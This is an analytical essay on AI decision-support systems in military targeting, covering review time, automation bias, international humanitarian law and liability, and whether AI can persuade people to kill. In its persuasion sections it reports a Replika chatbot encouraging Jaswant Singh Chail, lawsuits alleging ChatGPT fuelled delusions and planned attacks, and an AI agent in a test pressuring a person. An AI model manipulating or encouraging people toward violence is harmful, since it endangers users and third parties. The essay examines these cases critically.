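A reviewer needs time to find the evidence as well as to think about it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. It lists several causes of missed cues, including too little time, poor interfaces, and gaps in training, attention and motivation. In *Counting the Bandages*, each additional lookup by the AI reviewer caught fewer additional errors than the one before. If people are similar, extending a review from 20 seconds to five minutes could prevent more mistakes than extending it from 25 minutes to 30.

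War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes a day, the pace widely cited for the war with Iran, leaves 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure assumes one person makes every decision in turn. An army can add analysts more easily than commanders, because only a few officers have the authority to approve strikes, so the commander's final check is likely to be the shortest.

According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the US Air Force ultimately wants AI to help it hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each decision. Reviewing each target for 30 minutes would require 500 analysts working at once. War on the Rocks concludes that no military can both keep its present form of oversight and get the full advantage of such speed.

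A cap on nominations would solve this by reducing the number to review. With 100 hours of analysts' time, an army can review 1,000 nominations for six minutes each or 200 for 30 minutes each. Even if the longer review caught no more errors, the smaller batch would contain only a fifth as many. If the army kept the nominations with the strongest evidence, precision would rise too. Lawfare blames the American process for selecting targets more than AI, but points out that AI increases the number of targets an operator can engage and magnifies old sources of error. A cap limits that effect, but it also means leaving some genuine targets alone, so commanders are unlikely to welcome it in a large war.

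### Being able to say no

A reviewer may notice an error and still approve the nomination. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when an organisation demands a long justification for departing from a system's recommendation, but none for following it, people gradually stop disagreeing even when they have good reasons to. The hotline workers overrode the tool despite needing a supervisor's approval, so such a rule doesn't always stop people from disagreeing. But they were deciding whether to investigate a family, and they had no quota of investigations to meet.

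An army could require analysts to justify approvals in writing, just as they justify refusals. It could also let analysts send a case back without proving that the person is innocent, and keep refusals out of promotion decisions unless an independent review found them careless. None of the experiments described here tested such protections in a targeting unit. They would not help an analyst who lacks the evidence to spot an error, but they require few resources, and without them an army may waste its improvements at the earlier steps.

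Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, recommend making one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and having operators review each target carefully at every stage. Green's objection applies here if the named person is a junior analyst with three minutes per file. It is weaker if that person also controls the threshold, the time allowed and the number of nominations.

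They also recommend logs. A log lets investigators find out which step failed, though it doesn't stop a strike. War on the Rocks cites the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, where a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. To do this for a DSS, an army would have to record the reviewer's first judgement, the system's recommendation and the final decision, and later add who the target really was. Campagner and colleagues use these four facts to determine whether the person or the machine corrected the other. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that if software takes over the weighing of civilian harm, the senior officials responsible must understand how accurate it is. Nobody can tell them that without a record of who the targets really were.

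### When delay costs lives

The military objection to human checking is that it burdens the people doing it and that their interventions can make things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because the computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual correction makes a crash more likely. She says that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security and can overload people already under stress.

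The example is persuasive for a catapult launch, where the aim is clear and the computer has the relevant measurements. In targeting, the reviewer often has to judge whether the measurements are about the right person. But hesitating can also do harm. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which an AI highlights a single building while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. If the building holds a rocket crew, sending the case back for a second source may give the crew time to fire.

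A commander can compare the two risks. Let *p* be the probability that the nomination is wrong, *W* the number of innocent people a mistaken strike would kill, and *D* the number of lives saved by attacking a genuine target now and not after further checks. Striking now saves more lives than it costs only if

(1 − *p*) × *D* > *p* × *W*

If one nomination in ten is wrong and a mistaken strike would kill five people, *D* must be greater than about 0.56. A crew loading rockets aimed at a town could easily meet that threshold. A junior militant asleep at home probably would not, because waiting two days to confirm his identity will seldom lead to half a death on average. The formula also leaves out civilians who die when the target is genuine, and counting them would make an immediate strike harder to justify.

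Mistaken strikes can also slow an army down. In a scenario published by Small Wars Journal (2025), a coalition aborts an AI-assisted strike at the last moment. Had the strike gone ahead, the partners would have lost trust in the AI and demanded a halt to joint operations while they investigated. A commander who skips checks to save time therefore risks losing more time later, although the delay would affect the whole coalition while the time saved would appear in his own unit's figures.

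## Can an AI persuade a person to kill?

Harari's stronger claim is that a computer could use language to turn people who would otherwise harm nobody into killers. He reasons that people kill for stories and computers can now tell stories, so computers can get people to shoot.

Both premises are reasonable, but they aren't enough to support the conclusion. Harari's main example to Noema of how stories unite people is the image of Jesus, which believers reproduced billions of times over about 2,000 years. He calls the network of cathedrals the nerve centre of that story, because preachers there could tell people either to help the poor or to fight the infidels. A chatbot can supply a story, but not the church that blessed a crusader's war or the companions who went with him.

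There is also a gap between holding an opinion and acting on it. Someone may come to believe that a dictator deserves to die without ever considering killing him. To act on that belief, he has to decide to do the killing himself, find a way, accept the likely consequences and still be willing when he faces the victim. He can give up at any of these points. An experiment that asks whether people agree with a statement measures only a change of opinion.

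### Opinions, petitions and pound coins

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included crowd workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare.

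The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a short time rather than from special insight into the person.

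The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so part of the AI's advantage came from larger donations by people who would have given something anyway.

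Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation decision. A companion chatbot can keep talking to the same person every day, which might make an effect last, but the researchers did not test that.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 76,977 British adults, tested 19 models on 707 political issues. In a follow-up on one of the models, 36% to 42% of its effect remained after a month. The study gives some reason to doubt Harari's account of how machines would persuade. Giving the models information about participants increased their effect by less than half a point on average, although Harari expects a chatbot to become more persuasive as it learns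 about the person. Models that argued from facts also did better than models that told stories, which is the opposite of what he expects.

The "facts" did not have to be true, since the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This fits Harari's view that truth has no natural advantage over fiction. The results also do not fully refute his idea about intimacy, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which is too short for people to form a deep attachment to a chatbot.

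*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested a chatbot on three policy issues and found it no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video. The chatbot's model was older than most of the models that beat the debaters, and a polished advertisement may be more persuasive than someone typing replies.

The most useful evidence that an AI can change what people do, as well as what they think, comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second experiment, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign, which is a large effect for a few minutes of chat.

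But the models and approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause. The extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, whom the AI had got to do something they already agreed with.

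Killing someone is very different from signing a petition. If the same pattern held for killing, though, the people most at risk of acting would be those who already wanted to hurt someone, and an AI would have much less success persuading a contented person who had never thought of it.

The first of the two experiments also tested effort by letting participants click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked with a persuasive AI clicked only 2.3 times more on average, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. If an AI has so little effect on a brief, dull task, its success in getting signatures is a poor guide to whether it could persuade someone to risk his freedom or his life.

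### When a robot gives the orders

An AI may not need to persuade people if they will obey it. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and many continued despite the apparent harm. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński gave the experimenter's role to a humanoid robot.

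The experiment also had a control group in which a human gave the orders, according to the news service Science in Poland. Nobody received a real shock, and ethical rules limited the supposed shocks to 150 volts, the level of the tenth button. Two people withdrew in each group, so participants do not seem to have resisted the robot's orders more than the human's.

The robot gave instructions to study volunteers in a university laboratory and didn't have to give them a reason to hurt a stranger. Its authority came from the university, which the volunteers could assume would not let anybody come to serious harm. The robot is closer to Harari's AI bureaucrat than to his persuader. The experiment also resembles the drone simulation described earlier, where a text box influenced civilians nearly as much as a talking humanoid did.

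In a later experiment, reported in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) had participants do dull work under a robot or a human supervisor. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, obedience was 63% under the robot and 75% under the human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. The result is evidence against the idea that machines have a power over people that human superiors lack, but the task harmed no one, so it doesn't establish how soldiers would respond to a robot that ordered them to fire.

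### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged long messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika.

The sentencing judge in *R v Chail*, Hilliard (2023), heard six days of psychiatric evidence and found that Chail had conceived of the killing earlier that year, before he became psychotic. Chail told one psychiatrist that he wanted above all to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot can't have given him the original idea.

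The chatbot, Sarai, may still have helped Chail to carry on. He told it that he was an assassin and later that he believed his purpose was to kill the Queen. When he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, it reassured him. Dr Brown, the psychiatrist in charge of his care, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal young man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed with Brown about whether Chail was psychotic, but he also thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced Chail's intentions.

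Sarai encouraged Chail, but he was also attached to her. He told Brown that the prospect of being united with her after death had been a considerable motive, and the judge accepted that he held a delusional belief about this by December. He had experienced imaginary companions since childhood, including a female one, and came to believe that she and the chatbot were the same person. The app seems to have voiced a fantasy he already had. Harari's warning about intimacy fits this part of the case better than any of the persuasion experiments.

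Sarai had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. The same chatbot may therefore have helped to keep the plan going and then helped to end it, which makes it unlikely that it had a consistent aim of bringing about an assassination. More probably, it produced affectionate replies to whatever Chail wrote, without any consistent aim.

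Hilliard did not have to decide whether Chail would still have gone to Windsor if he had never downloaded the app. The court's findings support the claim that the chatbot encouraged an existing intent, but they don't establish that it caused the attempt. Chail received nine years in custody and a further five on licence (The Journal, 2023).

### What the lawsuits allege

Several American lawsuits make stronger claims about OpenAI's ChatGPT. These are allegations, and a complaint includes only the evidence that helps the person suing.

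In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in May 2026 (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). The family alleges that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, and that the chatbot "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions and helped him plan the attack. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available online and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity. Ikner pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start in October 2026.

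Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs, according to CNA's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*. In late May he also filed a civil suit accusing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of promoting a product they knew could harm users, according to CampusIDNews' *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting*.

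The family's complaint makes two claims that need different evidence: that the chatbot helped the attacker plan, and that it led him to decide to attack. Help with planning can make an attack deadlier even if the attacker had decided on it long before. To support the second claim, the family would need messages from before he had the idea and some sign that the replies changed his mind. OpenAI's response addresses both claims, but calling the chatbot's replies "factual" is a better defence against the charge of encouragement than against the charge of assistance, because factual replies can still help an attacker.

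The largest group of cases concerns a failure to warn rather than persuasion, and a company can be at fault for that even if its chatbot did nothing to inspire the attack. In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings. Families sued OpenAI in April, and 30 more suits followed by September, when Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 against the company over consumer harm and deaths. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that the new plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of knowing about the planned attack from the suspect's use of ChatGPT and deciding not to warn the authorities. OpenAI's staff had flagged the account, and Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

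A case from North Carolina comes closest to Harari's persuader. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises a suit which alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, and that it then produced a plan for murdering him. If that is accurate, the chatbot helped to create her motive as well as the plan. But it is unclear from "fuelled" how much she believed before the conversations began, and their complete record would be the best evidence on that.

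### A few successes among millions

Harari could accept all this and reply that a persuader who reaches millions of people doesn't need to be good at persuasion. If a chatbot talks with 200 million people and leads one in ten million to kill someone who would otherwise have lived, 20 people die. No experiment could detect such a small effect. Hackenburg's team recruited 6,923 people for the contest with the debaters. Even if researchers somehow tested that many people's willingness to kill and found no killers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 2,300.

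This is a good reason not to treat the experiments as reassurance about the general public. Even a very rare effect on vulnerable users would be serious for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and Chail's case shows what a vulnerable user might look like.

The same large numbers make individual cases hard to interpret. Suppose one in 100,000 of those 200 million users would kill someone in a given year without any influence from a chatbot. Then 2,000 killers would have chatbot conversations on their phones, and some of them would have written about their anger or their plans. Lawyers could present these logs in court even if the chatbots had changed nothing, so we can't measure how often chatbots cause violence by counting lawsuits. Investigators have to establish what each person intended before the conversations began, as the court did for Chail.

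A method of persuasion that succeeds one time in ten million is also much less useful against a particular person. Someone who wants a certain analyst to approve a certain strike would need a method that works on most people, and nothing in the petition or donation experiments suggests that such a method exists for persuading people to kill.

Harari's other way around the problem is for the AI to manipulate a ruler who commands an army. He told Noema that for an AI, manipulating a paranoid autocrat would be "like stealing candy from a baby". One success might then be enough, because the ruler's subordinates would do the killing. Harari cites the long history of courtiers who manipulated emperors, but gives no evidence about AI. That history also weakens his point a little, because a ruler with an AI adviser would still have generals, relatives and rivals who wanted to influence him, and some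 of them would have reason to turn him against the AI. Still, this version of the argument avoids the hardest step, since an autocrat may already have ordered killings.

### A false report may be enough

Soldiers have already agreed to use force, so a machine can misdirect them without overcoming a reluctance to kill. A soldier who would never shoot a man for delivering bread may shoot him, without any change in values, if a false report convinces the soldier that the man is carrying rockets.

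This makes deception a greater danger than persuasion in a targeting cell. A chatbot using argument alone to bring about a strike might have to persuade an analyst, a lawyer and a commander separately, while one false entry can mislead all three, as an old record apparently did at Minab. In the debating experiments, participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no connection with how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), which is another reason to worry about reports written by a language model.

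A commander who can question the software might be easier to sway than one who only reads its summary. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with one model was 41% more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words, and with another model it was 52% more persuasive. But the commander can also catch a mistake by asking where a claim came from and then checking the source instead of accepting the reply.

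An army has defences that Chail and the petition signers lacked. It has several people review a target nomination, and it teaches soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful commands. People can also say no. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in a test had put pressure on a real person, who refused.

Legal training should help a soldier who faces an argument for killing prisoners or civilians, because he knows that no argument makes it lawful. It helps much less against a false report that makes an unlawful attack look lawful. To guard against that, he needs to check the report against a source that the machine did not write or summarise.

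None of the officers in +972's reporting described software that talked a reluctant soldier into an attack, and the leaks about Minab don't mention any either. Secrecy could be hiding such a case, and armies have only recently put conversational models near their targeting staff. On present evidence, Harari's claim is plausible for a few isolated people who already have violent thoughts, but speculative for an officer at a targeting screen.

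Such an officer has more reason to fear a forged order or an invented intelligence report than an eloquent chatbot. Calling the headquarters that supposedly issued the order would expose a forgery, if he has time to call and the person who answers isn't relying on the same false report.

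## What does the law ask of the person who approves a strike?

Under international humanitarian law, an officer who approves a target has the same duties whether a computer or an informant proposed it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out most of these duties. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but its basic rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds every state.

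### Three duties

The first duty is distinction. Under Article 48, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Someone who drives ammunition to a gun crew may lose this protection, but someone who delivers bread to a base normally does not. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires attackers to treat them as one. Britain interprets this rule as applying only when substantial doubt remains after an officer has assessed the available information.

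An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate. The rule, quoted in *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two. Ten civilian deaths might not be excessive in an attack on a crew about to fire rockets at a town, but they would be very hard to justify in an attack on an army cook.

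Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account.

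Lawyers judge these decisions by the standard of a "reasonable commander". In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a version of it to General Stanislav Galić, whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected if he had made reasonable use of the information available. An officer who makes a mistake has therefore not broken the law if he checked carefully, but his defence is much weaker if he chose not to open a file that was available to him.

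### Checking one nomination

The analyst in the Airwars story had three minutes to confirm that Christo, who had a score of seven, belonged to the enemy army. The score has no legal meaning, so the analyst first has to know what it measures. A baker and a soldier could both get a seven, but the law allows an attack only on the soldier.

The analyst should then look for the facts most likely to show that the score is wrong. Christo's calls might coincide with deliveries, or a translator might read "launching soon" as an advertisement for a shop. Article 57 doesn't require the analyst to check every possibility, but a lookup that takes a minute and could clear an innocent man is plainly feasible if the target isn't about to move.

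The commander has to verify the target too, though he doesn't need to reread every phone transcript. He can rely on the analyst if he has good reason to think the analyst did the work. If he knows the unit allows three minutes per file and has no translator on duty, he doesn't have such a reason.

Doubt about who Christo is also affects proportionality. Suppose a strike would kill him and two civilian neighbours, and there is a 30% chance that he is a baker. If he is assumed to be a soldier, the expected number of civilian deaths is two. With the doubt included, it is 2.3, and there is a 30% chance that killing him has no military value. The treaty doesn't say whether officers must do this arithmetic, but a commander who receives only the estimate of two deaths can't do it.

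In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue from Israel's reported use of such systems that they now help identify, select and nominate targets, and can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. If Dorsey and Bo are right, an army can't meet its duty to verify targets just by having someone approve the strike at the end. It also has to verify the information that goes into the system and how the system uses it to name a target.

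### When is it reasonable to rely on the machine?

In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to a UN group of government experts, the United States asked when a decision-maker may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that a target is a military objective.

The law already lets commanders rely on other people's work, and it could let them rely on a machine under similar conditions. Relying on a machine is reasonable if the army has tested it on similar cases, the operator knows its usual mistakes and sees no sign of one, and the delay from a further check would probably do more harm than the check would prevent. A radar that classifies a missile over the open sea can meet these conditions more easily than software that infers from someone's phone calls whether he belongs to an army.

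Article 57 doesn't require a human to do the verifying. If software could compare every address with current maps and find schools more reliably than tired analysts, doing "everything feasible" might require an army to use it. By the same reasoning, a human signature doesn't satisfy the rule on its own. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may be acting lawfully if someone has already verified it properly, but probably isn't if nobody has and he could have opened the file.

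A system's overall accuracy does not settle an individual case. Even if 90% of the names on a list are correct, the chance that a particular man's name is correct is no longer 90% once the analyst has recognised a bakery's van in the photographs. The treaty doesn't set a percentage at which doubt becomes too great, and armies have been reluctant to name one.

Time pressure can excuse a shorter check, but the source of the pressure matters. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish inherent from induced shortages of time. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, whatever the defenders do. In Gaza, they argue, superiors reportedly created the shortage by pressing people to keep pace with the software. An analyst who has no choice about a three-minute limit can reasonably say that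 more checking wasn't feasible for him, but the officer who set the limit can't.

Amoroso and his co-authors also doubt that faster software gives people more time to decide. Someone has to check its output, and in nuclear early warning the checking could use up all the time saved.

### Can a number settle proportionality?

Dorsey worries that a DSS will reduce proportionality to a calculation. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths that a command fixes in advance. In American practice, a strike expected to exceed it needed approval from a more senior officer. The cut-off determines who has to decide, but whether the deaths are excessive depends on the target. With a cut-off of 15, a strike on one cook that was expected to kill 14 civilians would not need senior approval, but it would almost certainly be unlawful.

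Estimates of civilian deaths can also help protect civilians. A commander who has to guess may guess too low, and an investigator can check a written estimate against the actual deaths. Dorsey accepts that these systems can sometimes help prevent violations. But a commander may wrongly treat the estimate as enough to justify a strike. He should be able to explain why this particular target was worth these deaths without mentioning the cut-off.

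The reasonable commander standard could weaken over time. If nearly every commander accepts a system's estimates without question, a court may regard this as normal and therefore reasonable. To prevent that, a court could ask what a well-informed commander should know about automation bias and the system's record, instead of what commanders usually do.

### When is a mistaken strike a war crime?

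A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation for them, whatever the officers involved believed. Convicting an individual is harder because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An analyst who sincerely believes Christo is a soldier does not intend to kill a civilian.

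Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, asks what would have followed if the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003 had been a civilian aircraft. An operator who sees that the machine has targeted a civilian and deliberately lets the attack go ahead acts with intent. But an operator who trusts the machine too much to notice the error may lack the guilty mind, or mens rea, that the crime requires, and that bias can then become part of the defence.

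An analyst who thinks Christo may well be a baker and approves the strike anyway falls between these cases. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. ICC judges have generally read their statute more strictly, requiring the person to be practically certain of the consequence. The analyst's approval could therefore be a crime under the tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's.

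This standard is easier on careless operators than on careful ones. An analyst who opens the file, writes down that the calls match a delivery schedule and then defers to the score has left a prosecutor evidence of doubt, while one who never opens it has formed no doubts. Some national courts would treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them, but they would have to distinguish that from ordinary haste.

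Commanders may also escape liability. The ICC can convict a military commander who should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to stop them, but only if someone under his command committed a crime. If every analyst sincerely believed the system's recommendations, there may have been no such crime.

A prosecutor could instead argue that the commander committed the crime himself by approving the system. Amoroso and colleagues make a version of this argument about Lavender. They write that if Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it was not allowed to attack. They conclude that this breached the rules on distinction and proportionality and could make individuals criminally responsible.

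The arithmetic supports the first part. At 90% accuracy, an analyst who approves one name has a 10% chance of making a mistake, while a commander who approves 50 has a 99.5% chance of making at least one. The commander is therefore much closer to the certainty the ICC requires. But at 99% accuracy, a list of 500 names is about as likely to contain a mistake, and so are the lists that human analysts compile for any large war. If certainty of some mistake were enough for criminal liability, almost every long air campaign would be criminal.

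It would be more convincing to ask what the commander could have done about the errors. If he knew that one name in ten was wrong and refused a feasible check that would have caught half the mistakes, he chose to attack people he could have spared. That looks like a breach of the duty to take precautions, and in an extreme case it might be evidence that he was indifferent to whether the targets were civilians. Amoroso and his co-authors' conclusion depends on the accuracy of +972's account of how officers used Lavender, which the Israeli army disputes.

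Designers are further from the attack than the person who approves it. An engineer who trained a classifier years earlier usually knew nothing about the particular strike, and building a poor product isn't a war crime. The ICC generally requires an accomplice to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. An engineer who knowingly labelled rescue workers as militants in the training data, and knew the army would bomb people who resembled them, would be at greater legal risk.

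Coco recommends legislative, organisational and technical measures against overtrust. One legislative option would be to make it a crime to approve an attack recklessly. An officer who ignores obvious warnings could then be criminally liable, but so could the analyst with three minutes and no translator, unless the court considered who had set those conditions.

### Blame without a conviction

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this analyst's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the public focused more on the pilots'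 errors than on the automation that had shaped them.

The same operator can escape conviction, as Coco describes, and still get the blame, as Elish describes, because a newspaper, a disciplinary board or a promotion panel doesn't have to establish intent. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military said this was not a war crime because the crew had not known it was a hospital. It disciplined 16 people, including a general, and charged none of them with a crime. AI wasn't involved, but an AI-assisted mistake could easily end the same way.

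Elish's argument does not excuse an operator who had time, access to the evidence and permission to refuse, but approved a name without checking. That operator had real control and deserves some of the blame. Elish's term fits better when the organisation denied operators these things but still required their approval. Investigators should therefore establish what each person could have changed, since an officer who lowers the threshold affects the decision for thousands of names, while the analyst could have changed it for only one.

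Many lawyers and campaigners describe the proper role of people in such systems as "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means that a person understands the system well enough, and has enough time and authority, to make a real decision about the use of force. It became common in the debate about autonomous weapons, and Amoroso and colleagues extend it to DSS because an operator can have formal authority over every target and still do little more than rubber-stamp the machine's suggestions.

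Advocates of meaningful human control want armies to design systems around the people who use them, assign responsibility clearly throughout the chain of command, and train staff to resist both automation bias and pressure from superiors. They would put these requirements in a treaty or, failing that, in national military manuals. Manuals are easier to adopt, but an army can relax its own manual when it wants more targets. The word "meaningful" is also vague enough that two governments could sign the same clause while one gives its analysts an hour to review a recommendation and the other gives them a minute.

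### Can lawful strikes add up to too much?

Shereshevsky and the international lawyer Yuval Shany argue that a DSS can make a war more destructive even when every strike is lawful, because it finds more lawful targets than an army could previously find or attack.

Suppose each strike kills two civilians on average, and the commander correctly judges each time that this isn't excessive. If the army attacks every target, Shereshevsky's human-led process, which produces 100 targets a year, leads to 200 civilian deaths a year. His AI system, which produces 50 targets a day, leads to 36,500. Neither better identification nor a more careful operator would change that total.

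In the past, shortages of analysts, aircraft and information limited destruction even when the law did not. Soldiers also spared people they were legally free to attack, sometimes out of pity and sometimes because a target wasn't worth the trouble. The law never obliges an army to attack a lawful target, but an officer who receives 50 names each morning may feel he has to explain any he decides not to attack.

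More strikes could end the war sooner and save lives overall, particularly if the targets are rocket launchers or headquarters. Killing the ten-thousandth junior fighter is less likely to have that effect. An army would have to estimate how much the strikes would shorten the war, and it has an obvious interest in an optimistic estimate.

One remedy would be to assess proportionality over a whole campaign as well as for each attack, but it is hard to decide who would do it. Christo's analyst can't see the total, and Article 51 is about individual attacks. The separate law on when states may use force requires self-defence to be proportionate overall, but it applies to governments, and they seldom use it when choosing the next day's targets. Even if a government found that the campaign had gone too far, someone would still have to decide which lawful strikes to give up.

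Another approach is to interpret military advantage more strictly, so that the likely benefit of killing a low-ranking fighter counts for less as the list grows. This would fit the existing rule more easily, but commanders could answer that every fighter might fire a rifle tomorrow. A cap on nominations is simpler to enforce, but it is a policy that a government can drop under pressure, and an enemy that learned of it might gain from keeping its less valuable fighters among civilians.

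### Which rules mention decision-support systems?

Most of the new rules and proposals are about autonomous weapons. The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop for every strike.

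The two kinds of weapon differ in who selects the target. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), another American statement to the UN experts, gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. In American practice, the missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator picks a particular tank and fires, and as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find tanks by itself.

The directive covers software that points out possible targets to an operator if that software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It probably doesn't cover a separate decision support system such as Maven, which helps staff choose targets that other units then attack. The directive defines an operator as someone who "operates a platform or weapon system" (quoted in Sari, 2026), so an analyst reviewing names at a desk would count only if the software were part of a weapon. The directive binds Pentagon staff,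 but the Pentagon can rewrite it.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader, covering military AI in general, including decision support. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It calls for training that helps people who use or approve such systems to reduce the risk of automation bias, which is close to what Christo's analyst needs. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify how much training is enough or give anybody the power to check.

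At UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A decision support system (DSS) may identify and select a target, but the draft does not cover it because it does not carry out the attack.

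The boundary could still matter for a DSS connected to a weapon. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. On this reading, a drone that waits for an operator's approval only because of a software setting might count as an autonomous weapon, since it could attack without approval if someone changed the setting. The classification could differ under American practice, which is based on how an army uses the weapon.

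The December draft also tells states to prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible. This is odd in a text that excludes DSS, because a person who has already activated an autonomous weapon has fewer recommendations to defer to than an analyst who reviews them all day. The clause would still help a supervisor who can stop an attack, or an officer deciding whether to launch the weapon. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, also calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control.

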